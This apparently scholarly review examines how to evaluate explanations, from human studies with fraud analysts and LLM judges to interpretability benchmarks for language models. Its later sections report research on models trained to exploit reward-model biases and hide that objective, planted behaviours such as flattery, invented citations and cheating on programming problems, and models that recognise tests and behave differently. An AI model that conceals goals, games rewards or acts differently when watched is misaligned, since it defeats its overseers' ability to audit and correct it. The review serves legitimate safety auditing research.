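The argument for testing explanations on people has three premises:

1. People want an explanation for a purpose, such as deciding whether to approve a payment.
2. How much it helps them depends on what they already know and what they would have done without it.
3. A score computed only from the model and its data contains no information about what those people know.

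If all three are true, such a score cannot measure utility by itself.

The first premise has exceptions. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that understanding a model can be a goal in its own right. A scientist with that goal may care more about faithfulness than about anyone's performance on a task.

The second premise has mathematical support. Software produces an explanation from the features of a case and the model's output. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that an ideal decision-maker who already has both, and knows how they relate to the right answer, gains nothing from the explanation. Any benefit to real people must therefore come from showing them something they overlook or can't work out. For example, a list that points out a new shipping address helps an analyst only if they had missed it.

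The third premise is true only of scores that researchers develop without human data. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) collected five human judgements on each of 1,050 explanations and used them to train a filter that withholds poor ones. They argue that estimating users' satisfaction requires some feedback from users. Satisfaction is closer to plausibility than to utility, but the same reasoning applies to utility. A score might predict utility if researchers first checked it against people's performance.

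Two objections to human evaluation are that people favour explanations that are simple and match their expectations, and that they confuse the quality of the explanation with the quality of the model. For example, they may rate a heatmap poorly because it correctly shows a classifier relying on snow. The evidence for this confusion is mixed. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, told participants to judge whether an explanation showed the model's reasons, even if the model was wrong. Ratings did not differ significantly between right and wrong predictions. Clear instructions may therefore help, but comparing right and wrong predictions would not detect cases where the model is right for a bad reason.

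Both objections apply mainly to ratings. If researchers measure decisions instead, an analyst's taste in explanations doesn't affect whether a payment was fraudulent.

The expense and effort of human studies are harder to avoid. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, report that the analysts in the fraud study had to take time away from their regular work. Studies with experts are also hard to repeat, while studies with laypeople are much easier. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) ran two online experiments in which participants only had to judge how much fat was in a meal. They recruited 313 people for about $965 in total before fees, and got the same main results when they ran both experiments again.

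### Ratings, predictions and decisions

A researcher can ask people to rate an explanation, to use it to predict the model's output, or to make the decision that the model is meant to support. Ratings cost the least to collect and real decisions the most, so researchers could save money by collecting only ratings if all three methods led to the same conclusions.

Hase and Bansal compared people's ratings of explanations with their predictions of the model's output. In a simple forward simulation, the explanation can sometimes reveal the answer, since LIME's display may include the model's predicted probability. They therefore had participants study 16 explained examples and then predict the model's output for different cases. In a separate counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an altered version of the case.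 The model was wrong on half of the original cases, so participants couldn't succeed just by giving the correct label.

The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They worked with short film reviews or with the Adult dataset, and each test covered one of five explanation methods. LIME raised accuracy on Adult by 11.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.4 to 20.1). A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (1.0 to 18.1). These were the only significant improvements in 20 comparisons, and chance would produce about one if none of the methods worked.

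Participants also rated the explanations from 1 to 7. On Adult, they rated LIME highest on average, and it did help the most. But they gave the second-highest rating to a combination of several methods, which raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test on Adult, each extra rating point went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and 5.3 points. This range includes zero, so the study found no sign that ratings predict performance. But it can't rule out a link, because the upper figure would add up to about 32 points over the whole scale. The study did not test real decisions.

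Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four similar meals for which the AI had the fat content. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 participants were told the true fat content and predicted the AI's decision. In the other, 65 participants saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and decided for themselves. Everyone in these two groups saw both types of explanation.

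| Task and measure | Similar meals | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred this type | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding: share who preferred this type | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred the similar meals when they predicted the AI's answer, but they preferred the ingredient lists when they made decisions, even though the similar meals better helped them notice the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort explains the difference. People predicting the AI's answer have to study the explanation, and they found the ingredient lists more demanding. When making a decision, people can skip the explanation and follow the recommendation.

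This is good evidence against choosing an explanation by asking people which one they prefer. The evidence against prediction tasks is weaker. Accuracy on the prediction task was the same for both types of explanation, and overall accuracy on the decision task did not differ significantly either. The prediction task missed the difference between them when the AI was wrong. The study also compared only these two types, both made for a simulated AI, and different people did the two tasks.

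The decision experiment is one of the few in which adding explanations to the AI's recommendation seemed to improve accuracy, which was 74% with explanations and 68% with the recommendation alone. However, only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations. The reported statistics also suggest that the test treated all 2,016 answers from 84 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

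Chen and Talwalkar describe a study in which their group worked with an expert on peer review to design a simplified version of matching submitted papers to suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods believed the highlights were helpful, but they made significantly worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores.

### Designing a study

Suppose that a payment company with 40 fraud analysts wants to know whether to add a list of features to their screens.

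The company first has to choose a measure, such as the money it loses through wrong decisions, and a limit on the extra time it will accept. Before anyone sees the results, it should set the cost of each kind of mistake and decide which comparison matters most. Ratings and confidence are still worth collecting because they can show why analysts ignore an explanation, but they shouldn't determine whether it succeeded.

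The main comparison is between analysts who see the model's score with the list and analysts who see the score alone. A third group should see a placebo list of random features, as in the second fraud experiment. Because a placebo could mislead analysts about live payments, this part of the study should use past payments whose outcomes are known. Adding a group without the score would test whether the model helps, which is a separate question from whether the list helps.

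Including an aid that doesn't explain the model would also be useful. In the peer review study, Chen and Talwalkar's group highlighted passages that were similar in the two documents. People made better decisions with these highlights than with the score alone or with the model explanations.

The participants should be the company's own analysts, both new and experienced, since the two groups may need different help. Researchers should be careful about asking them to think aloud. When Buçinca and colleagues had 11 people do this while making decisions about meals, 8 preferred similar meals as explanations, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking about the explanations made participants study them more closely. These participants were mostly graduate students rather than online workers, so their background may also have played a part.

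The share of fraud in the test and the model's error rate should both match those in real work. In the meal study, for example, if people's accuracy on right and wrong recommendations stayed the same, showing similar meals would lead to better decisions overall than showing ingredient lists as long as the AI was right less than 83% of the time. Above that level, the lists would be better. The AI in the study was right 75% of the time, and the lists' small advantage on correct recommendations was not statistically significant. Researchers who add mistakes to study how people handle them should therefore report the results for right and wrong outputs separately, so that others can recalculate the average for a realistic error rate.

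The company can randomise by payment or by analyst. Randomising by payment largely cancels out practice effects and differences in skill, but what an analyst learns from one list may influence the next decision made without one. Assigning each analyst to a single condition avoids this at the price of a much larger sample. A standard correction divides the number of decisions by

$$1+(m-1)\rho,$$

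where $m$ is the number of decisions per analyst and $\rho$ is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With 40 analysts, 250 decisions each and a correlation of only 0.02, the 10,000 decisions provide as much information as about 1,670 independent ones. That is fewer than the 4,800 needed to detect a gain of three points in the fraud study.

After the test on past payments, the company could give the list to half of its analysts for several months. The analysts may use it differently as they gain experience, so the company should record how often they look at it. It should also wait for late fraud reports before counting errors, and recheck the results whenever it retrains the model. In a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 13 of 34 researchers and practitioners reported difficulty fitting explanations into people's workflows. A single session would be unlikely to reveal this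 problem.

### What an explanation could add and what people gain

A study that finds no benefit leaves open whether the explanation was poor, the analysts used it badly or there was little to gain in the first place. Guo and colleagues developed a framework to separate these possibilities. They describe a decision as a choice of action $a$ whose payoff $u$ depends on an unknown fact $s$. For a payment, the action is to approve or decline, and the unknown fact is whether it is fraudulent. They then calculate the best average payoff that anyone could achieve with information $v$:

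$$R_V=\mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid v\right]\right].$$

This is the payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely fraud is for every value of $v$ and always chooses the better action. Without information about the individual payment, this decision-maker has to treat all payments alike.

For example, suppose 15 of 100 payments are fraudulent and each payment is for $100. Approving a fraud costs $300 and declining a legitimate payment costs $80, as in the second fraud experiment. When analysts see the score, they decline 20 payments, of which 8 are fraudulent. They approve the other 7 frauds and decline 12 legitimate payments, at a cost of 7 × $300 + 12 × $80 = $3,060. The last two figures in the table are also invented.

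| Decision-maker | Loss on 100 payments |
|---|---|
| Ideal, with no details of the payment (approves everything) | $4,500 |
| Analysts with the score | $3,060 |
| Analysts with the score and a list of features | $2,900 |
| Ideal, with all the details | $1,500 |

Guo and colleagues define three quantities. The theoretic value of explanation is the most anyone could gain from the details, here $4,500 − $1,500 = $3,000. The human-complementary value is the part of that gain the analysts don't yet achieve through their own decisions, $3,060 − $1,500 = $1,560. The behavioural value is what people actually gain from the explanation, $3,060 − $2,900 = $160. The list therefore achieves about a tenth of the $1,560 improvement that was still possible.

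Strictly speaking, the human-complementary value starts from what the ideal decision-maker could achieve knowing only the analysts' decisions. In this example, the best policy is to follow them, so the loss is the same. The analysts are right 81% of the time, while approving everything would be right 85% of the time. If the payoff were accuracy, the ideal decision-maker would therefore overrule them and approve everything, and their decisions would have no value, even though they are valuable when the payoff is money.

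A researcher can estimate the first two quantities before showing anyone an explanation. If the theoretic value is small, no explanation can help much with that decision. If the human-complementary value is small, people already make good use of the information. These estimates are uncertain for images and text, because hardly any two cases are alike. Guo and colleagues group similar cases, and the estimate depends on how they group them. The limit will also be too low if people know something that isn't in the records.

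To demonstrate the framework, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people had to tell genuine hotel reviews from deceptive ones. In the other, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The table shows how much explanations changed people's accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Words highlighted by LIME | +10 (7 to 13) |
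| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive reviews | Words highlighted at random | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Book reviews | Four types | 0 to +1 |
| Beer reviews | Four types | −2 to 0 |

People were poor at spotting deception on their own, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. For the book and beer reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions reflected. Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers who had used the framework beforehand would have expected the explanations to fail on that task. This is plausible, but they already knew the results, and a prediction made before a new experiment would be stronger evidence.

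The random highlights contain no information about the review, yet people improved almost as much with them as with LIME. If the two estimates are independent, LIME's advantage over random highlights lies between about −2 and +8 points. Much of the gain may come from something other than LIME's choice of words, such as closer reading. Researchers can use the framework to show that a task leaves room for improvement, but they still need a placebo, such as random highlights, to find out whether the explanation's content produced the gain.

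### Language models as judges

Developers who can't afford a study with people increasingly use a language model to grade explanations. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners for *ExCritique*. The five who worked at large technology companies said automated judges were almost always the default for evaluating open-ended text. Participants found the scores hard to interpret and verify. One professor's solution was to have people annotate a small part of the data and compare their answers with the automated scores.

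*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to grade explanations from five methods, including SHAP and LIME. The model rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much it would help someone take the right next step). It gave ratings in four roles, from machine-learning developer to end user. The study produced 17,252 sets of ratings.

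GPT-5.4 gave explanations an average faithfulness rating of 4.25 on synthetic data and 3.84 on three public benchmark tables, which Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues call real-world data. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, because GPT-5.4 received a description of the task and the explanation but could not run the model to check whether the explanation was right. For SHAP and LIME, its faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a deletion score. They correlated strongly with the explanations' stability, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly reflect a general difference between SHAP and LIME.

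The prompt also named the explanation method and the type of model. The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in faithfulness ratings, and SHAP scored highest. GPT-5.4's ratings may reflect the explanations or what the model had learned about SHAP's reputation. Researchers could test this by swapping the method names or by shuffling the numbers in an explanation while keeping its SHAP label.

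Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with those of 48 people recruited online and found a correlation of 0.693. They calculated it from 32 pairs of average ratings, covering four explanations rated on eight qualities. All four explanations were for one case from a public table about customers leaving a telephone company.

Pooling ratings of different qualities can produce a high correlation between a language model's ratings and people's, even if the model can't identify the better explanation. Suppose that people give explanation A a 6 for clarity and a 3 for actionability, and give explanation B a 5 and a 2. The language model gives A a 5 and a 2, and B a 6 and a 3. People rate A higher on both qualities, while the model rates B higher on both. The rank correlation over the four pairs of ratings is still 0.6, because people and the model both rate clarity higher than actionability.

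The correlations for individual qualities ranged from 1.0 for simplicity and transparency to −0.89 for actionability. Actionability is the quality closest to utility, and the explanations that people rated higher on it tended to get lower ratings from GPT-5.4. But four explanations are too few to support firm conclusions. They can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement has a 1 in 24 chance of occurring by luck.

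A larger study might find that a language model reproduces people's ratings very well. That still wouldn't establish utility, because ratings are a poor guide to decisions, as the experiment with meals shows. Nor does a correlation carry over automatically from one measure to the next. Suppose that the judge's ratings have a correlation of 0.693 with people's ratings, and that people's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how much explanations help. The correlation between the judge's ratings and helpfulness could then be anywhere in the range

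$$0.693\times0.5\pm\sqrt{(1-0.693^2)(1-0.5^2)},$$

which runs from −0.28 to 0.97. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues don't propose to replace human evaluation. They recommend using the judge to screen large numbers of explanations and to choose which ones to study with people.

### Simulated users

Researchers can also simulate the person who uses an explanation. Chen and Talwalkar's group at Carnegie Mellon University proposes this as part of a three-step workflow. Researchers first define a specific use with experts in the field, then select explanation methods and alternatives that aren't explanations, and then compare them. They start with inexpensive tests to narrow the choice and end with a study of real users.

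One inexpensive test is a simulated user evaluation, or SimEval. The researcher trains a machine-learning model on the information a person would see, together with the right answers. For fraud review, each training example contains the payment details, the score and the explanation, and the answer is whether the payment was fraudulent. If the model is more accurate on new payments with one type of explanation than with another, the first type contains more useful information for the task, at least in a form the model can learn from.

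The test improves on a deletion score by using the data and the decision from the real application. Chen and Talwalkar report that SimEvals for the fraud system showed no benefit from explanations, which matched the analysts' results. This agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Guo and colleagues' proof implies that a perfect learner with all the payment details and the score would gain nothing from any explanation, however useful it was to people. A SimEval can therefore show a benefit only if it hides some of the details from the learner or if the learner, like a person, fails to use them fully.

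A SimEval can also miss explanations that help people without containing information about the right answer. For instance, a note that the model is often wrong about new customers is the same for every payment, so it contains no information about which payments are fraudulent. But it could make an analyst check new customers more carefully. Chen and Talwalkar themselves say that SimEvals should not replace user studies, since SimEvals aren't designed to imitate how people decide.

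Other researchers ask a language model to play the user and predict another model's output from an explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that such simulated users can bypass the explanation. A language model that can work out the likely output from the input alone will do well even if the explanation is useless. Researchers can check for this by testing the simulated user with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes tests of this kind with both people and language models. Predicting outputs is only a proxy for making real decisions, so even a simulated user that closely matched people's predictions would have to be checked again on those decisions.

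### Validating a score for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a more limited role for automatic scores, which they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would test whether sparse or stable explanations help the people who perform a particular task, rather than assume that such explanations are good for everyone. If explanations with better scores led to better decisions, developers could use the score to compare new explanations for the same task.

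In their survey, 15 of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, so the need for something like this is clear. Only 4 had run a user study, while 12 had used quantitative measures. But the proposal is still an outline and includes no example of a score that has passed such a test.

The first validation would take a lot of analysts' time. Suppose the payment company wanted to check whether a deletion score predicts how six types of explanation affect its analysts' decisions. It would need seven groups, one for each type of explanation and one that saw only the model's score. At 2,400 payments per group, the sample needed to detect a three-point gain in the fraud study, the company would need 16,800 payments. Reviewing them at 45 seconds each would take 210 hours. Even then, the study couldn't validate the deletion score if all six explanations had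 about the same effect, because there would be no differences to predict.

If the validation succeeded, the company could test many new versions of its explanations at little cost. It would still have to repeat some tests with analysts, especially after using the score to choose a version, because a developer who tries thousands of settings may find one that gets an excellent score without helping anyone. The company would also need new evidence before using the score for a different decision, such as whether to approve a loan, because the relevant knowledge and the consequences of mistakes would be different.

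## Does the same problem affect interpretability research on language models?

Researchers who study language models also lack known answers, and their models are harder to describe. A fraud model has named inputs, such as the amount and the shipping address, but a language model works with billions of unlabelled internal numbers. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers do. One kind of explanation is a circuit, which consists of the components and connections that carry out a particular task. Another kind comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

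Nobody has a complete, correct explanation of a language model in everyday use, so researchers test their methods on small models built to contain a known circuit, on short text tasks, and on larger models they have trained to have a hidden behaviour.

### Small models with a known circuit

The tool Tracr converts a short program directly into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The circuit is known exactly, but most of the network's weights are zero, unlike those of a model trained on data. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits with more natural weights.

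Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and one component should hold the value of 3x. The output is 5 when x = 1 and 14 when x = 4. During training, software copies the component's value from the run with x = 4 into the run with x = 1, and the output should change from 5 to 14. The software also swaps the values of components that have no role in the program, and the output should then stay at 5. An older training method didn't check these unused components, and Gupta and colleagues found that the components often affected the output. With the check, the 16 main models passed both tests on all the validation data.

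Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on these 16 models. ACDC, which tests connections by changing them and observing the output, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns what to keep and what to switch off. If you picked one score from each method at random, ACDC's would be higher about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had not found a clear difference between the two methods.

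Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on the best language models. Their results weaken this claim. Subnetwork probing depends on gradients, and the trained models had unusually small ones, possibly because training continued until they passed every test. A method can therefore fail because of how the researchers built the model, as happened with some of the handcrafted networks for tabular data. Each model also performs only one small task.

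A researcher can find the right components without understanding what those components do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) extends InterpBench to score explanations of what the components do, as well as whether the right ones were found.

### Short tasks in ordinary models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared circuit-finding methods mainly on models trained on ordinary text. In one of its four tasks, Mary and John go to a store, John gives an apple to someone, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Mary". The other three tasks are sums with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions.

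Since the true circuits are unknown, the benchmark measures how well a proposed circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the whole model $N$. Software leaves the circuit alone and replaces everything else with values from a run on an altered input, for example one with different names. The score is

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the strength of the model's preference for the original answer over the altered input's answer, and $\varnothing$ means that everything has been replaced. If the preference is 5 in the whole model, −5 with everything replaced and 4 with only the circuit left alone, then f = 9/10. The benchmark averages the gap between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so a smaller gap is better.

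Mueller and colleagues also trained one transformer with a known circuit for the task with names, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the circuit's connections above the others. They measured this with the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. The table compares these results with the average gap on two ordinary models for the same task. Exact patching replaces connections one at a time and measures the effect of each replacement. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate these effects.

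| Method | Known circuit: AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2: gap (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: gap (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, values from an altered input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes (compares internal values without changing them) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
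| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Exact patching had the best score on GPT-2 but did worse than random choice on the known circuit. It is slow, so Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the poor result. They also note that replacing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

The two versions of attribution patching differ only in their replacement values. The version with average values did slightly better on the known circuit, but with only one such circuit, the difference between 0.73 and 0.78 could be due to chance. Its gap on GPT-2 was almost ten times as large as the other version's. The gap score uses values from an altered input, so it favours methods that do the same, much as deletion scores for tables favour methods that share their replacement value. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did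 well on all three models, which is better evidence for the method than a high score on any one of them.

The circuits became less complete as the tasks became more realistic. For the largest model, Llama-3.1, the best method's gap was 0.01 for the sentences with names, 0.09 for the questions about colours, 0.11 for easy science questions and 0.18 for harder ones. Random choice gave a gap of about 0.74 on all four. The score depends on the model's preference for one answer over another, and even the science questions have one correct letter to compare with another. That preference is much harder to define for a request for advice on a contract, which has many acceptable answers.

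Another part of the benchmark tests whether researchers can locate a concept inside a model. To add 17 and 25, for example, a person carries a 1 to the tens column. If a researcher has found the model's "carry" signal and replaces it with the signal from 30 + 47, which has no carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The results were at chance for one model and only slightly encouraging for the other. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have a carry signal, or may store it in a form the methods can't find. The "correct answer" here is the researchers' hypothesis about how a model adds, so a failure may show that the hypothesis is wrong.

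### Scores for sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. *SAEBench* (2025) collects several indirect scores. One, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier deliberately trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male. The test then removes the autoencoder features most closely associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

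In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested three of these scores on synthetic internal states built from 16,384 known features. He trained 35 autoencoders on these data and added a perfect one that reported the true features. On spurious correlation removal at its usual setting, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When 500 features were removed, this score had a correlation of −0.64 with true quality, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. Targeted probe perturbation, at its usual setting, had a correlation of about zero with true quality.

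A score based on sparse probing, which checks whether a few features are enough to recognise a concept, did much better. Its correlations with true quality ranged from 0.48 to 0.87 for features that the autoencoders were large enough to represent. But on the simplest version of the task, probes using 16 features were more than 99% accurate for nearly every autoencoder, even though the autoencoders' true quality ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not test two other scores this way because they require real text, and he acknowledges that a score that passes on synthetic data could still be wrong for a language model.

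Tests of usefulness have also given conflicting results. *AxBench* (2025) compares ways of steering a model towards a concept and, according to its title, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Those baselines included asking for the concept in the prompt, according to Chanin's summary. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings and reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. In MIB, features from sparse autoencoders were no better for locating concepts than the model's raw internal numbers. None of these results shows that the features are false, but a researcher who needs to steer a model or find a concept should try the simpler methods too.

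### Hidden behaviours that investigators have to find

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave investigators a task closer to the work of a safety team. They trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a system that scores answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model by testing its behaviour, examining its internal state and searching its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed.

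The exercise measured whether a whole investigation reached the right conclusion. It tested utility rather than faithfulness, because a team could identify the objective without understanding how the model computed anything. It is also weak evidence about the interpretability tools, since the teams could find the answer in other ways. An outside investigator of a commercial model may not have access to the training data.

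Bricken and colleagues (2025) made this test repeatable by replacing the human teams with AI agents. Sheshadri and colleagues extended the approach to a varied set of models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigating agent. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. They produced 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

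With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internal state. It used another language model to write many varied openings and collected the target model's continuations. Tools that examined or changed the internal state helped the agent with some models but hindered it with others, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall. Steering the model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often produced false confessions.

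Sparse autoencoders clearly helped in one case. With the autoencoder's features, the agent discovered in 8 of 16 runs that a model had been trained to oppose AI regulation, compared with 1 of 16 without them. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 with the tool that used varied openings. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems, and the agent failed to work this out even though the features pointed to competitive programming. As in the fraud study, relevant information did not reliably lead to better conclusions. A more capable agent or an experienced researcher might have made better use of it.

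### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by briefly giving a model extra training on one subject, whereas a behaviour that develops during normal training may be mixed up with everything else the model learns. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this extra training left obvious signs in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers could identify the subject by comparing a model's internal state, even on unrelated text, before and after the training. The paper calls these signs artificially strong compared with those of realistic training.

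The method used to plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. The behaviours were the same, but some models may have displayed them more often, which would also make them easier to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this difference. They used seven training methods to give models with about one billion parameters one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same habit displayed it about equally often. They then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal state, to get evidence for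 identifying the habit.

The oracle's success rate averaged 41.1% for models trained directly. It was 16.3% for models that learned a habit by imitating a trained model's outputs, although they displayed it about as often as the directly trained models did. The rate was 10.8% when Szablewski and colleagues built the habit into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unwanted behaviour might really develop.

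This is good evidence that success with a planted behaviour can depend on how researchers planted it. It doesn't provide a success rate for behaviours that develop naturally, because the models were small, the habits were harmless and the researchers changed only one stage of training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* recommends mixing in unrelated training data, but this didn't reliably make the test harder. In eight comparisons by Szablewski and colleagues, it made the habit harder for the oracle to detect in two cases, easier in two and about the same in four.

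*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking that the model displays the planted behaviour, that it keeps its general abilities, and that its outputs and internal state remain natural. The paper's comparison of earlier work lists the exercise by Marks and colleagues as reporting only how often the behaviour occurred.

A model in public use may have no earlier version without the unwanted behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues got their best results by comparing each model with a reference model, but they point out that many of the most advanced models have no natural reference model. Researchers can still check individual claims about such a model, for example by changing an internal feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. A correct prediction supports the claim, but it can't show what the explanation has missed.

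### Models that recognise a test

A fraud model gives the same payment the same score in a test and in real use. A language model also uses the same weights in both settings, but test prompts often differ from real ones, and the model may respond to the difference. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A test result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for a later version.

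*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this recognition inside six models. A simple classifier using the models' internal states could distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts, with an AUC above 0.7 in every model. The AUC is not comparable with the 20.6%, and it doesn't show that the models acted on the difference. The classifier may also have detected differences in style between the two sets of prompts.

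*EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of this ability in the most advanced models, explains that recognition can distort results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But it cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that when reasoning models said they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour.

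When a model recognises a test, an explanation can therefore be faithful to what the model computed during the test and still be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. This is a minor concern for the sentence about Mary and John, because recognising a test is unlikely to change which name the model chooses. It matters more for deception or dangerous requests. Suppose a model refuses a request only because it recognises a test. A circuit that leaves out the recognition would suggest that the model will also refuse a real user, while a more complete circuit could reveal the problem.

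Researchers may also be able to change a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal state so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Because they had trained in this behaviour deliberately, the adjustment might not work as well on a model that had learned it in ordinary training.

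Replaying real conversations would remove many of the clues that reveal a test, because the model would receive the same text the user sent. This is harder for an agent that browses websites or runs programs, since researchers have to simulate whatever its actions would affect, and the agent may recognise the simulation as a test. Rare behaviours are also hard to find. If a model deceives users in one conversation in a million, researchers would have to replay about three million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.
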